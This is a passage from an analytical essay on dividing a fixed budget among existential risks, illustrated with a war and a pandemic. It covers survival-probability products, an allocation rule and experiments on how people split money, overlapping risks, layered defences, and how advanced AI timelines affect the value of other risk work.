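The reductions are complements, though very weak ones. If a second funder added another $100 million, so that both risks got the full amount, S would rise by 1.708 points. The separate gains add up to 1.70, so each reduction makes the other more valuable by less than a basis point. Moving the whole budget from B to A lowers the worth of a point off A from 1.10 to 1.08 points off B. Differences in worth can justify spreading the money only if this exchange rate changes as money moves, and it does. But $100 million takes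 1.25 times as many points off A as off B, so the funder would have a reason to start paying for B only if the rate fell to 0.8.

### When the risks are large

In Appendix D of *The Precipice*, Ord describes several surprising effects of combining risks, which grow stronger as the total risk rises. One is that the total risk can be far lower than the sum of the individual risks. If humanity faces four independent risks of 50% each, its chance of surviving all four is one in sixteen, so the total risk is about 94%, while the individual risks add up to 200%.

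Eliminating such risks also brings increasing returns. Removing one of the four lowers the total risk only from 94% to 88%. Removing the second lowers it to 75%, the third to 50%, and the last to zero. Each removal doubles the chance of survival, which adds more percentage points when that chance is already high. Returns also increase if people work on all four risks in parallel. Halving each risk from 50% to 25% lowers the total by 25 percentage points, and halving them all again lowers it by 27.

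Removing the first risk raises the chance of survival by 6 percentage points and removing the last raises it by 50, so a funder who judged this effort by its early results could easily give up too soon. This increase in returns from one risk to the next is separate from how quickly spending on any one risk runs out of good opportunities.

Ord also shows that larger risks can matter far more than their size suggests. Of two independent risks of 10% and 20%, eliminating the smaller lowers the total risk by 8 percentage points and eliminating the larger lowers it by 18. The larger risk is therefore 2.25 times as important, although it is only twice as likely. With risks of 10% and 90%, the reductions are 1 point and 81 points. The relative importance of the larger risk equals the ratio of the larger risk to the smaller, multiplied by the ratio of the probability of surviving the smaller risk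 to that of surviving the larger. For risks of 10% and 90%, both ratios are 9, so the larger risk is 81 times as important.

This affects how people who disagree about one risk should value work on another. Suppose spending the $100 million on A reduced the risk of war by only 0.5 points. If the risk of war is 10%, spending on the pandemic adds 0.72 points to total survival, compared with 0.49 for spending on war. If the risk of war is 90%, spending on the pandemic adds only 0.08 points, while spending on war still adds 0.49. The two options tie when the risk of war is about 39%. Two people can therefore agree on what each project does and still rank the projects differently because one is much more pessimistic about war.

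### Survival divided by addressability

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, work out how to divide a fixed budget among risks to maximise S. They assume that the risks are independent, that returns are constant, and that the budget is too small to eliminate any risk. Each risk has a survival probability s and an addressability a, which is how much s would rise if the whole budget were spent on that risk.

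Their rule ranks risks by the ratio s/a, which they call "complacency", from lowest to highest. Complacency is high if humanity will probably survive the risk anyway, or if money can do little about it.

The ratio comes from comparing the effects of spending a small fraction f of the budget on either of two risks. Spending it on risk 1 raises S by a_1 × f × s_2, while spending it on risk 2 raises S by a_2 × f × s_1. Risk 1 is the better choice if a_1 × s_2 is larger than a_2 × s_1, or equivalently, if s_1/a_1 is smaller than s_2/a_2.

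Spending money on a risk also raises its ratio. Once risk 1 has received a share v of the budget, its ratio is

(s_1 + a_1 × v)/a_1 = s_1/a_1 + v.

Spending the whole budget on any one risk raises that risk's ratio by exactly 1. The funder should give money to the risk with the lowest ratio until it reaches the next lowest, then split further money equally between those two until they reach the third, and so on until the money runs out. With two risks, the funder should fund both only if the gap between their ratios is less than 1, so that the budget can close the gap with money left over. The risk with the lower ratio then gets a share of the budget equal to one half plus half the gap.

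Elga and colleagues illustrate the multiplication with two catastrophes, one that humanity has a 4% chance of surviving and another that it has a 40% chance of surviving. The chance of surviving both is 1.6%. Raising the 4% to 9% increases that chance to 3.6% (9% × 40%), while raising the 40% to 80% increases it to 3.2% (4% × 80%). The first improvement is better, even though it adds only 5 percentage points instead of 40, because it multiplies the chance of surviving both by 2.25 instead of 2.

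If each of those improvements would use the whole budget, complementarity is strong enough under the rule to justify splitting the money. The ratios are 4/5 = 0.8 and 40/40 = 1, so the gap is 0.2, and the worse risk should get 60% of the budget. The survival probabilities then become 7% and 56%, and the chance of surviving both is 3.92%, which is higher than if all the money went to either risk alone.

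With three risks, the rule can give one of them no funding. Suppose humanity has a 20%, 50% and 60% chance of surviving the three risks, and spending the whole budget on one would raise its figure by 20, 40 or 30 points respectively. The ratios of survival chance to possible gain are 1, 1.25 and 2. The funder spends a quarter of the budget on the first risk, which raises its ratio to 1.25, and divides the rest equally between the first two. The final shares are 62.5%, 37.5% and zero, and the overall chance of survival is 12.7%. An equal three-way split gives 11.8%, less than the 12.0% from spending everything on the first risk.

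### How close two risks have to be

Those examples involve enormous risks and budgets that change them by tens of points. With smaller numbers, the case for spreading resources is more easily overturned. Suppose two risks each have a survival probability of 90% and an addressability of 5 points. An even split raises both to 92.5%, for a total survival probability of 85.56%. Spending everything on one gives 95% × 90%, or 85.50%. Even though the two risks are identical, spreading gains only 0.06 points.

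If one addressability falls from 5 points to 4.7, the ratios become 18 and 19.1. The gap is then more than 1, so the more addressable risk should get the whole budget. Nobody can estimate the effect of a programme against war or pandemics accurately enough to tell 5 points from 4.7.

The rule also gives a general test of closeness. Find the percentage by which the whole budget would increase survival of the better risk. The other risk should get money only if the better risk's advantage over it, also as a percentage, is smaller than that, or in symbols, if

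(a_1/s_1) ÷ (a_2/s_2) < 1 + a_1/s_1,

where risk 1 is the better one. In the running example, the left side is 1.36 and the right side is 1.011. Risk B would have to be within about 1% of being as good a use of money as A before it received anything. The ratios themselves are 90 for A and 122.5 for B, so A would need to receive 32.5 budgets, or $3.25 billion, before B caught up. At constant returns, $1 billion would already have eliminated risk A altogether.

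The gain from spreading a budget across risks is also proportional to the square of the risk reduction the budget can achieve. For two identical risks, an even split beats concentration by a²/4, where a is the reduction the whole budget could achieve in either one. That is 6.25 basis points when a is 5 percentage points, but only 0.25 basis points when a is 1 percentage point. A funder who can reduce a risk by a point or less can safely ignore complementarity between independent risks, but it matters for a group of governments able to cut several large risks by tens of points.

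Vasco Grilo raised a similar objection when Elga presented the study on the Effective Altruism Forum. Grilo pointed out that one of the study's examples used disaster probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leave a survival probability below 0.1%. He thought humanity's real chance of avoiding extinction in the near term was close to 100%, and that funders could therefore add up the reductions.

His argument uses the product formula. If the two risks are r_1 and r_2, and the funder reduces them by d_1 and d_2, then

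gain in S = (1 − r_2) × d_1 + (1 − r_1) × d_2 + d_1 × d_2.

If neither risk is above 10%, the two bracketed factors are at least 0.9, and the last term is negligible for small reductions. The gain is then roughly d_1 + d_2. Leaving diminishing returns aside, Grilo would spend all the money on whichever risk it reduces by the most percentage points per dollar.

Elga agreed that the effect is modest when survival probabilities are above 90%, and noted that Ord also says it is tiny when all the risks are close to zero. But he calculated that if humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small increase in the first chance adds 10% more to the overall chance of survival than an equal increase in the second. If the first chance is 80%, it adds about 24% more.

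A correction of 10% can decide between two projects whose costs are nearly the same, but it is small compared with the other uncertainties, since Ord thought his own estimates could be three times too high or too low. He put AI risk at 10% and the risk from engineered pandemics at 3%. On those estimates, cutting AI risk by one percentage point is worth about 1.08 times as much as cutting pandemic risk by one point. For someone who puts AI risk at 90%, it is worth 9.7 times as much. Grilo's objection therefore holds against anyone who shares his or Ord's view of the risks, but not against someone who expects a catastrophe from AI.

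Diminishing returns usually matter more than the product of survival probabilities in deciding whether to spread resources across risks. With the square-root curves from the previous section, diminishing returns lower A's share of the best split from 100% to 61%, and multiplying the survival probabilities raises it to 65%.

Because survival is a product of probabilities, a funder offered a price per basis point off one particular risk has to multiply the reduction by the chance of surviving everything else before comparing it with other offers. A price per basis point off total risk already includes this correction.

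### How people divide the money

Elga and colleagues also tested whether people follow the rule. They asked participants to imagine running an organisation that reduces existential risk, with $100 million to divide among efforts to prevent three independent disasters. For each disaster, participants saw its probability and how much spending the whole budget on it would change that probability. Their aim was to minimise the chance that at least one disaster would happen.

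The researchers built 120 of these tasks, choosing the numbers so that the best answers covered the full range from concentration to an even split. Each participant did six. After the researchers removed everyone who failed an attention check, 2,072 people remained, all of them in the United States, across three versions of the experiment:

- 783 people saw how much the money would reduce the probability of each disaster.
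- 797 saw how much it would increase the probability of avoiding each disaster.
- 492 also saw the factor by which the whole budget would multiply that probability. A budget that raises survival from 40% to 80%, for example, has a factor of 2.

In the version that described reductions in disaster probability, people divided the money more evenly than they should have. The researchers measured evenness by entropy, which is zero when one risk gets everything and highest when all three get the same. The average was 1.03 for participants and 0.83 for the best allocations. (Assuming natural logarithms, which fit the figures, a split of 50%, 30% and 20% has an entropy of 1.03, and a split of 64%, 29% and 7% has an entropy of 0.83.)

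Some of this evenness may come from averaging. The researchers describe a bias in participants' mean allocations, and a mean can be even when no individual's allocation is. If half the participants put everything on one disaster and half put everything on another, the average is an even split.

Participants also gave too little to the disasters humanity was least likely to survive. To measure this, the researchers fitted a simple model to both the participants' allocations and the best allocations. The model assumes that people give more to a risk if it is more addressable and less if it is easier to survive, but that they treat these as separate considerations instead of dividing one by the other. In the original version of the experiment, participants gave addressability about 80% of the weight it had in the best allocations, but survival only 27%. So they understood that money should go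 where it works, but mostly missed that it works better against a risk humanity will probably not survive.

One possible explanation, that participants misunderstood the task and tried to maximise the sum of the three survival probabilities, fitted their answers poorly. Participants doing this should have spent everything on the most addressable risk.

Changing the description did not help. Allocations for the same task remained similar across the three versions, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.90. The researchers also report no statistically detectable difference in mean allocations, but this adds little evidence because the three shares in every task add up to 100%, so the overall mean is always one third. The new descriptions may have made the answers worse. The correlation between participants' allocations and the best ones fell from 0.74 in the original version to 0.52 in both of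 the others, and the weight on survival fell by more than half.

The multiplying factor seems to have confused people more than it helped them. It should have made the task easy, because the risk with the largest factor is always the first one to fund, but 59% of the people who saw it failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other versions.

These results may not apply directly to foundations or governments. Elga and colleagues acknowledge that they tested members of the public instead of policymakers, and that constant returns are unrealistic. The risks were also far larger than most estimates of the real ones. The researchers drew survival probabilities and addressabilities at random between 1% and 99%, so a typical world in the experiment was more likely to end than to survive, and $100 million could often change a disaster's probability by tens of percentage points.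 The product matters greatly under those conditions. The experiment did not test small risks with constant returns, where it is nearly always best to concentrate spending, and where people who still preferred even splits would be further from the best answer.

### The worst-first heuristic

Earlier experiments found what looks like the opposite mistake. In *The Worst-First Heuristic*, Lewis, Feiler and Adner (2022) studied "conjunctive risk", where success depends on several uncertain events all happening. A new product, for example, may need both a working technology and willing customers. Across nine experiments with 3,653 people, participants put too much effort into the least likely requirement.

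Suppose you win a prize only if two independent events happen, one with a 20% chance and the other with a 40% chance. You can raise the 20% to 35% or the 40% to 70%. Both improvements raise the chance of winning from 8% to 14%, so they are equally good. The researchers had expected people to prefer the 30-point improvement because the number is bigger, but most of the bias was toward the 15-point improvement.

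In the first study, 252 people decided whether to do a dull typing task to improve their odds of winning a real bonus of up to $1. Each person saw pairs of equivalent offers at different times, one to improve the less likely event and one to improve the more likely one. They accepted 59% of the offers to improve the less likely event and 49% of the offers to improve the more likely one. In a follow-up with 248 people, the researchers added between 1 and 4 points to the offers for the more likely event. People were still between 5 and 9 percentage points less likely to accept those offers, even though they gave a higher chance of winning for the same amount of typing.

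Lewis and colleagues explain this by negativity bias, the tendency to give more weight to whatever looks bad. People see the least likely event as the biggest obstacle, so they judge every improvement by its effect on that event. The pattern also appeared among managers who read about a business project in words instead of numbers, and among people choosing which of two probabilities to reduce.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Elga and colleagues, whose participants neglected the risks they were least likely to survive. Part of the difference could come from the tasks. A person can prioritize the worst risk, give it half the money, and still underfund it if the best allocation would have given it 80%. In the typing experiments, people could only buy an improvement or refuse it, so they could not compromise in this way.

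That explanation is incomplete. Applied to the 20% and 40% events, the weights that Elga and colleagues estimated predict that people would put about 62% of a budget on the 40% event, when the best split is even. Lewis and colleagues instead found a preference for the 20% event. Differences in attention may explain some of this discrepancy. Lewis and colleagues excluded many participants for inattention or for misunderstanding the instructions, and found signs that less attentive people favor the improvement with the larger number of points. Giving both tasks to the same people would be a better test than comparing the two sets of experiments.

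The two biases lead to different mistakes when a funder chooses between A and B. A funder picking a single programme may give the war too much weight because it is the bigger threat, while one dividing a budget may give each risk a comfortable share.

Elga and colleagues suggest that decision-makers should compare complete budgets, each labelled with how much it would reduce total risk, rather than individual projects. Experiments by Lewis and colleagues partly support this, but also show that the label alone may not be enough. The bias remained when they told people how each improvement would change the overall chance of winning. It did not appear when they presented the same decision as a choice between two complete lotteries, which is closer to choosing between whole budgets.

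## Risks that share causes, defences or an order in time

Multiplying the probabilities of surviving each risk gives the overall chance of survival only if the risks are independent. A world war and a pandemic probably aren't independent, because bad government could make both more likely and a war could wreck the hospitals needed to contain an outbreak. A large store of food might help people survive either. A danger that will be over in ten years also leaves less risk to prevent than one that will last for centuries.

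### When one world faces both dangers

For any two risks, independent or not,

total risk = P(A) + P(B) − P(both).

P(both) is the chance that each danger would destroy the world even without the other. Adding the two risks counts the loss of humanity's future twice in that case, though it can happen only once.

In the running example, the war (risk A) has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and the pandemic (risk B) a 2% chance. If they are independent, the overlap is 0.2% and the total risk is 11.8%. But suppose the war would also destroy every world that the pandemic would destroy, perhaps because only the worst-governed worlds fail to contain a pandemic, and those worlds always end up in a ruinous war. The overlap is then the whole 2%, and the total risk is 10%. Removing B alone doesn't reduce the total, because the war still destroys the worlds that the pandemic would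 have destroyed. Removing A alone reduces it by 8 percentage points, and removing B after that eliminates the other 2, so the two reductions are strong complements.

Some risks instead exclude each other. A catastrophic war between rival powers requires a divided world, so hardly any world faces both that and a permanent tyranny under one world government. Because the two risks barely overlap, reducing either by one percentage point reduces the total risk by about one point, whatever happens to the other.

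| How A and B are related | Total risk | $100 million on A removes | $100 million on B removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world faces both | 12.0% | 1.00 points | 0.80 points |
| Independent | 11.8% | 0.98 points | 0.72 points |
| B threatens only worlds that A would destroy | 10.0% | 0.80 points | 0 |

(The last row assumes that spending on A is equally effective in worlds that B threatens and in worlds that it doesn't.)

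Strong complements might seem to call for a split budget, but here they don't. If a share s of the money goes to A in the last case, the total falls by

0.8s + 0.08s(1 − s) points.

The second term is the gain from worlds that survive only if both programmes succeed. It never exceeds 0.02 points, so the funder does best by spending everything on reducing risk A. Funding work on risk B would make sense only after others had removed nearly all of risk A.

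Most real pairs of risks probably overlap more than independent ones would, but not completely. Suppose half of all possible worlds are fragile, with an 18% risk of A and a 3.6% risk of B, and the other half are robust, with risks of 2% and 0.4%. The averages are still 10% and 2%. Although each risk is nine times as high in the fragile worlds, the overlap rises only from 0.2% to 0.33%, and the total risk falls from 11.8% to 11.7%. The $100 million would reduce the total by 0.97 percentage points if spent on A and 0.67 if spent on B, much as before. Correlation between small risks therefore barely changes how a funder should divide money between them. More importantly, it gives the funder the new option of spending the money on making the world less fragile.

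### Shared causes and who gets the credit

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) describe risk factors as events or conditions that weaken humanity's defences against many risks, even if they could never cause extinction themselves. For example, a regional war could make governments less willing to cooperate against a pandemic or other threats.

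Suppose that spending $100 million on better government would reduce the share of fragile worlds from 50% to 44%. Risk A would fall by 0.96 points, risk B by 0.19, and the total by 1.11. This is the best use of the money, since spending it directly on A would reduce the total by only 0.97 points. But a foundation with separate teams for war (A) and pandemics (B) could easily reject it, because each team can reduce its own risk more through direct work. The war team can reduce its risk by 1.0 point instead of 0.96, and the pandemic team by 0.8 instead of 0.19.

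A compound risk raises a different problem about credit. *Compound existential risk*, a reference article from the effective altruism community, defines it as an existential risk that arises from two or more distinct events, which need not be existential risks themselves. For example, climate change might set off a race to build advanced AI by increasing international tension. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a smaller example, the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. Extra planes had been diverted to the airport after a terrorist attack at another one, and the congestion forced planes to taxi and take off along the same route.

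If one percentage point of total risk comes from a war followed by a pandemic, and humanity would recover from either alone, then preventing either one removes the whole point. If one funder prevents the war and another prevents the pandemic, each can truthfully say that its project was enough to remove a full point, but total risk falls by only one point. The two reductions are substitutes, because once one is made, the other has none of this risk left to remove. In general, reductions are substitutes when a catastrophe requires both events, and complements when either event would be enough to cause one.

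Published estimates for separate risks can hide these mixed cases, because someone has to decide which risk to file them under. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* (2023) estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe if, by 2070, someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as humans across most kinds of work. It gives 5.7% for catastrophes in which humans lose control of the AI, and 6.0% for other AGI-related catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear wars that AI makes more likely. If a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, corrupted public debate and this led to a nuclear war, the whole catastrophe would fall under loss of control in its model, though another researcher could reasonably count it as nuclear risk. Giving leaders more time to decide whether to launch, which the same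 piece recommends, might prevent that catastrophe just as well as making the AI safe.

A funder can compare total risk with and without a project, given what other people are likely to do, and need not decide which risk to credit for the reduction. The difference in total risk is the right figure for choosing the next project, but adding up these differences across projects may count the same reduction several times.

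### Three layers of defence

A similar structure exists within a single risk, because a disaster usually has to get past several defences before it kills everyone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response stops it from becoming a global catastrophe, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. Let c be the chance that a risk gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past response, and e the chance that it then gets past resilience. The probability of extinction is

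p = c × g × e.

Suppose there is a 50% chance of a dangerous outbreak, a 20% chance that such an outbreak becomes a global catastrophe, and a 20% chance that the catastrophe kills everyone. The risk of extinction is the product of the three, or 2%. Halving any one of them halves that risk to 1%, so equal proportional cuts are worth the same. But equal cuts in percentage points can differ in value. Taking 10 points off the chance of an outbreak lowers the risk of extinction to 1.6%, while taking 10 points off either of the other two lowers it to 1%.

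Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which of the three probabilities a budget could halve the most times. A large asteroid impact would cause global damage almost immediately, so g is close to 100% and very hard to lower. Spending on response would be wasted, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids or securing food supplies.

The formula alone gives no reason to fund all three layers. Suppose the $100 million would reduce the failure probability of any one layer by 40%, which takes B from 2% to 1.2% as before, and that half the money would achieve half as much. If the funder gives a share x to one layer and the rest to another, the remaining risk is

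2% × (1 − 0.4x) × (1 − 0.4(1 − x)) = 2% × (0.6 + 0.16x(1 − x)).

An even split is the worst way to divide money between two layers, because the term with x(1 − x) is largest when the two get equal amounts and zero when one gets everything. This happens because the same amount of money cuts a layer's failure probability by a larger proportion as the layer improves. The first $50 million cuts the probability by a fifth, from 100% to 80% of its original level, and the next $50 million cuts it by a quarter, from 80% to 60%.

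Here, the funder wants to lower a product of failure probabilities, which favours lowering one of them as far as possible. This reverses the result for separate risks, where the funder wants to raise a product of survival probabilities, which favours raising the lowest one.

Suppose instead that each dollar cuts a layer's failure probability by the same proportion, however much the funder has already spent. If the layers respond equally well to money, every way of splitting the budget leaves the same risk. If one layer responds better, it should get the whole budget. The next table compares these cases with one of diminishing returns, where the number of times a layer's failure probability halves grows with the square root of spending on that layer.

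| What each extra dollar does | All on one layer | Even split over two | Even split over three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the same number of points | 1.20% | 1.28% | 1.30% |
| Removes the same proportion | 1.20% | 1.20% | 1.20% |
| Removes a shrinking proportion (square root) | 1.20% | 0.97% | 0.83% |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three layers because of diminishing returns. They add that this tends to be true only when the total budget is relatively large. Their advice therefore applies the ordinary rule of equal marginal returns within one risk. It's plausible for governments, which could run out of cheap ways to detect outbreaks and then spend on food stores, but it gives a small donor no reason to fund all three layers.

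The formula also assumes that strengthening one layer leaves the others unchanged. For an engineered pandemic, restrictions on buying DNA might stop careless amateurs but not determined terrorists. The attacks that still happened would be harder to contain on average, so halving c would not halve p. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge leaving out such interactions. Their example is traffic restrictions in a pandemic, which could delay research on a treatment but might also hinder malicious groups.

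### Defences that serve many risks

Each risk has its own c, g and e, but a single project can reduce several risks. For example, underground refuges stocked for many years could help people survive both a war and a pandemic. If risks A and B were independent and spending $100 million on refuges cut each by a tenth, the chance of surviving both would rise by 1.16 percentage points, compared with 0.98 from spending the money directly on A.

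This causes trouble for a funder who first assigns 60% of the money to war and 40% to pandemics. The refuges serve both purposes, so dividing their cost between the two risks has little meaning, and neither team may want to pay for them. It would be better to list the available projects, estimate how much each changes total risk, and let the split between named risks follow from that.

Few defences work against every risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that a pandemic spreads with people and may miss isolated communities, whereas an intelligent agent trying to kill everyone could anticipate where survivors would hide. They also cite Nick Beckstead's argument that extra refuges would add little because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some of the same protection.

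In *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yang and Sandberg (2023) propose an even broader defence, which is to improve how groups combine information and make decisions. They compare it to the pole that helps a tightrope walker recover from a gust of wind or a stumble. As evidence, they cite experiments in which groups that did well on one kind of task also tended to do well on others, with a single factor explaining 43% of the variation in performance. They also describe a prediction market, in which people bet on future events, that forecast disease rates more accurately than extrapolating past trends did.

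These findings make it plausible that better institutions would help against many risks. But small groups solving set tasks are very different from governments in a crisis, and the experiments don't show how much a given sum would reduce the chance of a war. Broad improvements can also have drawbacks. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that closer global coordination may make countries more dependent on each other, and so more likely to fail together. They leave open whether the next dollar is better spent on a specific risk, a group of similar risks, or an underlying risk factor.

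### State risks and step risks

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state risks from step risks. As *State vs. step risk* explains, a state risk comes from being in some condition and accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. Without a way to deflect asteroids, for example, the chance of a large impact is higher over twenty years than over ten. A step risk comes from moving to a new condition, such as a world with very powerful AI, and doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes that Toby Ord calls step risks transition risks.

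If a state risk has a small chance h of causing a catastrophe in any year, the chance over T years is

1 − (1 − h)^T ≈ h × T.

Suppose the figures in the running example cover a century and the danger is the same every year. Risk A is then about 0.1% a year and risk B about 0.02%. If something ended both risks after ten years, only about a tenth of each would remain to prevent. The $100 million would then reduce A by about 0.1 percentage points or B by about 0.08, instead of 1.0 or 0.8.

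A would still be 1.25 times as good as B, so the shorter period is no reason to move money between them. But it does change how they compare with a step risk. Suppose the funder could also use the $100 million to make a dangerous transition safer by 0.3 points. If A and B last the whole century, the safer transition is the worst of the three options. If they last ten years, it is three times as good as A.

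Those figures are for projects that reduce risk by the same amount every year. An emergency stockpile that would have expired within ten years loses none of its value, while a treaty that takes fifteen years to negotiate loses all of it. Timing can therefore matter more when choosing between two projects against the same risk than when choosing between risks.

*State vs. step risk* also argues that most existential risk comes from transitions, because human activity causes most of it and risks from human activity tend to be step risks. This inference is weak, since nuclear war is a human-caused risk that lasts as long as the weapons do. Engineered pandemics are harder to classify. Inventing the technology might count as a step, but the danger could continue for as long as anyone can make a virus. Ord's estimate of the risk from engineered pandemics is about thirty times his estimate for nuclear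 war, so how they are classified greatly changes the total state risk.

### Whether advanced AI settles the other risks

Some people think that AI will soon end the other risks. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost everything, could reduce most other existential risks. It argues that a misaligned superintelligence may cause an existential catastrophe itself, while an aligned one would be powerful enough to prevent all further catastrophes. Either way, total risk would stop growing soon after superintelligence is created, and work on war or pandemics would matter only until then.

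The argument divides survival into three parts:

chance of survival = chance of reaching the transition × chance of getting through it × chance of surviving afterwards.

If the last factor is 100%, reducing A or B can only improve the first factor. That work could still be valuable, since humanity has to reach the transition to benefit from it, but if the transition is ten years away, the work would lose about nine tenths of its value.

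*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the more cautious claim that sufficiently advanced AI "could remove or reduce many other risks", for instance by helping to avoid wars and counter new bioweapons. If AI arrived after ten years and cut the later risk from A and B by 90%, the remaining ninety years would be as dangerous as nine years are now. A and B would carry nineteen years' worth of today's risk, compared with ten if AI removed the later risk entirely. Work on them would therefore be worth nearly twice as much, provided that the effects of that work lasted.

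Nobody knows the date of the transition either. A funder might think it equally likely to happen in ten years, in forty years, or not within the century. On average, state risks would last for 50 of the next 100 years, and steady work on them would keep half its value. Planning only for the earliest date would greatly undervalue that work.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* derives the end of all other risks from the definition of an aligned superintelligence, but the definition doesn't support that conclusion. Wars often happen because governments want incompatible things, and they may still do so even with brilliant advisers. Ending the risk of war might require one AI to have authority over every government, or all governments to accept the same settlement. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1951 that, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human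 extinction, a return to barbarism, or a single world government with a monopoly on major weapons. Nuclear weapons changed war a great deal, but none of those things happened. One failed prediction proves little about AI, but it shows how easy it is to expect a new technology to settle everything.

AI may also make the other risks worse before it makes them better. The 6.0% estimate in *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* includes wars and pandemics that AI makes more likely, and is slightly higher than the estimate for losing control of AI. Both estimates are judgements, but they count against the assumption that A and B stay constant until the transition and then disappear. Suppose half of the century's risk of war falls within the ten years before advanced AI arrives. Spending the $100 million on A would then remove about 0.5 points, more than the 0.3 points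 from making the transition safer.

Reducing the other risks could also make the AI transition go better. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* lists war among the things that could increase AI risk, since a government at war may be less willing to delay a powerful system for safety tests. A peace programme may therefore deserve credit for part of the reduction in AI risk, even if it looks nearly worthless when only its benefits before the transition are counted.

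The possibility that AI destroys humanity is a weaker reason to neglect other risks than people sometimes suppose. By the product formula, a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI reduces the value of work on earlier risks by only 10%, and the reduction reaches 90% only for someone who thinks such a catastrophe is 90% likely. Even then, AI work isn't automatically the better choice, because an AI project still has to reduce the risk by enough to justify its cost.

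### When delay is a way to reduce risk

People can also partly choose the date of the transition. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* guesses that each year of delay would reduce AI risk by about one percentage point by giving researchers more time to make AI safe. On Ord's figures, a year of delay would add only about 0.0001 percentage points of natural risk and 0.001 of risk from nuclear war. The case for delay looks strong on those numbers, but the one-point figure comes from guesses that AI risk was 50% in 2022 and that making AI safe would take fifty years.

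A reduction in AI risk is worth less if it comes from delay than if it comes from better research. If research removes a point of AI risk without changing the date, humanity faces A and B for no longer than before. If a year's delay removes the same point, humanity also faces another year of A and B, which together add about 0.12 points in the running example. The reduction from delay is therefore worth only about 0.88 times as much as the reduction from research. With Ord's much lower figures for war and natural pandemics, the two would be worth almost the same.

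Bostrom describes a simple model by Binder (2021) of how long to wait. Each year of waiting multiplies the chance of reaching the transition by 1 − h, where h is the yearly risk from everything else, and raises the chance that the transition goes well by some proportion. Waiting is worthwhile as long as that proportion is larger than h. If safety research raises a 90% chance of success by half a percentage point a year, the proportional gain is about 0.56%, well above the 0.12% yearly risk from A and B. As research slows, the gain will eventually fall below h. Lowering the risk of war or pandemics delays that point, which makes a longer wait worthwhile.

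Bostrom often favours a fairly early launch, but mostly for reasons other than existential risk. He considers the interests of people alive now, and assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it if all goes well. Launching at once then increases their life expectancy unless it has more than about a 97% chance of killing everyone. Most of the deaths that count against waiting in this calculation come from ageing and disease, which are not existential catastrophes. Bostrom notes that if future generations also count, even very long delays can in theory be best, provided they reduce existential risk.

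The people who decide when to launch an AGI may not share a funder's aims. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. A technique that halves the danger of a launch could persuade a reckless developer to go ahead years earlier, and total risk would then fall by less than half, or even rise.

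## Whether the worlds saved are equally worth saving

The calculations so far have given all surviving worlds the same value, whichever catastrophe they avoided. Philip Trammell's *Which World Gets Saved* (2018) challenges this by contrasting wars with asteroids. The catastrophe that a world narrowly avoids is evidence about what kind of world it is, and some kinds have better prospects than others.

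### From the risk to the world

Trammell's argument has three premises:

1. Preventing a catastrophe makes a difference only in worlds where it would otherwise have happened.
2. Those worlds may differ systematically from the average world, in ways that affect how good their futures would be.
3. How they differ depends on the risk. War mostly threatens the violent ones.

The value of preventing a catastrophe is therefore the expected value of the future given that this catastrophe would otherwise have happened, and it can vary from one risk to another. This holds even if nobody finds out whether the effort mattered. If a peace programme prevented a war without anyone knowing, the world is still probably more prone to war than people thought.

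Trammell illustrates this with two views of human nature. Violence might keep declining until humanity is permanently at peace, or people might never manage better than about one world war per century. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 70% chance that the world is peaceful and a 30% chance that it is violent. If the world survives, its future is worth 100 if it is peaceful and 20 if it is violent. An existential catastrophe makes the future worth nothing in either case. The pandemic (risk B) is equally likely in both worlds, but the war (risk A) is nine times as likely in the violent one.

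| | Peaceful world | Violent world | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Value of the future if it survives | 100 | 20 | 76 |
| Risk B (pandemic) | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Risk A (war) | 2.9% | 26.5% | 10% |
| Share of worlds saved from the pandemic | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Share of worlds saved from the war | 21% | 79% | 100% |

A world saved from the pandemic is worth 76 on average, the same as any other. A world saved from the war is worth

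(0.7 × 1 × 100 + 0.3 × 9 × 20) ÷ (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 9) = 124 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 36.5.

A point off A is therefore worth 0.48 points off B. With constant returns, the $100 million could take 1.0 point off A, which is worth 0.48 points off B, or it could take 0.8 points off B. All the money still goes to one risk, but now to B. With square-root returns, A's share of the money falls from 61% to 26%.

The result depends on how much more likely war is in the violent world. If war were only twice as likely there, a point off A would be worth 0.83 points off B, and the whole budget would still go to A under constant returns. The budget would switch to B when war is about 2.2 times as likely.

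The comparison also depends on where the peace programme reduces risk. The calculation assumes it removes the same proportion of the risk of war in both worlds. If it instead took one percentage point off the risk in each, it would save peaceful and violent worlds in the same 70–30 mix as the pandemic programme, and each point of risk it removed would be worth just as much. A hotline that only fairly cooperative governments would use might have this effect. So a funder needs to know where a programme removes risk, which can't be inferred from the fact that most of the risk lies in violent worlds.

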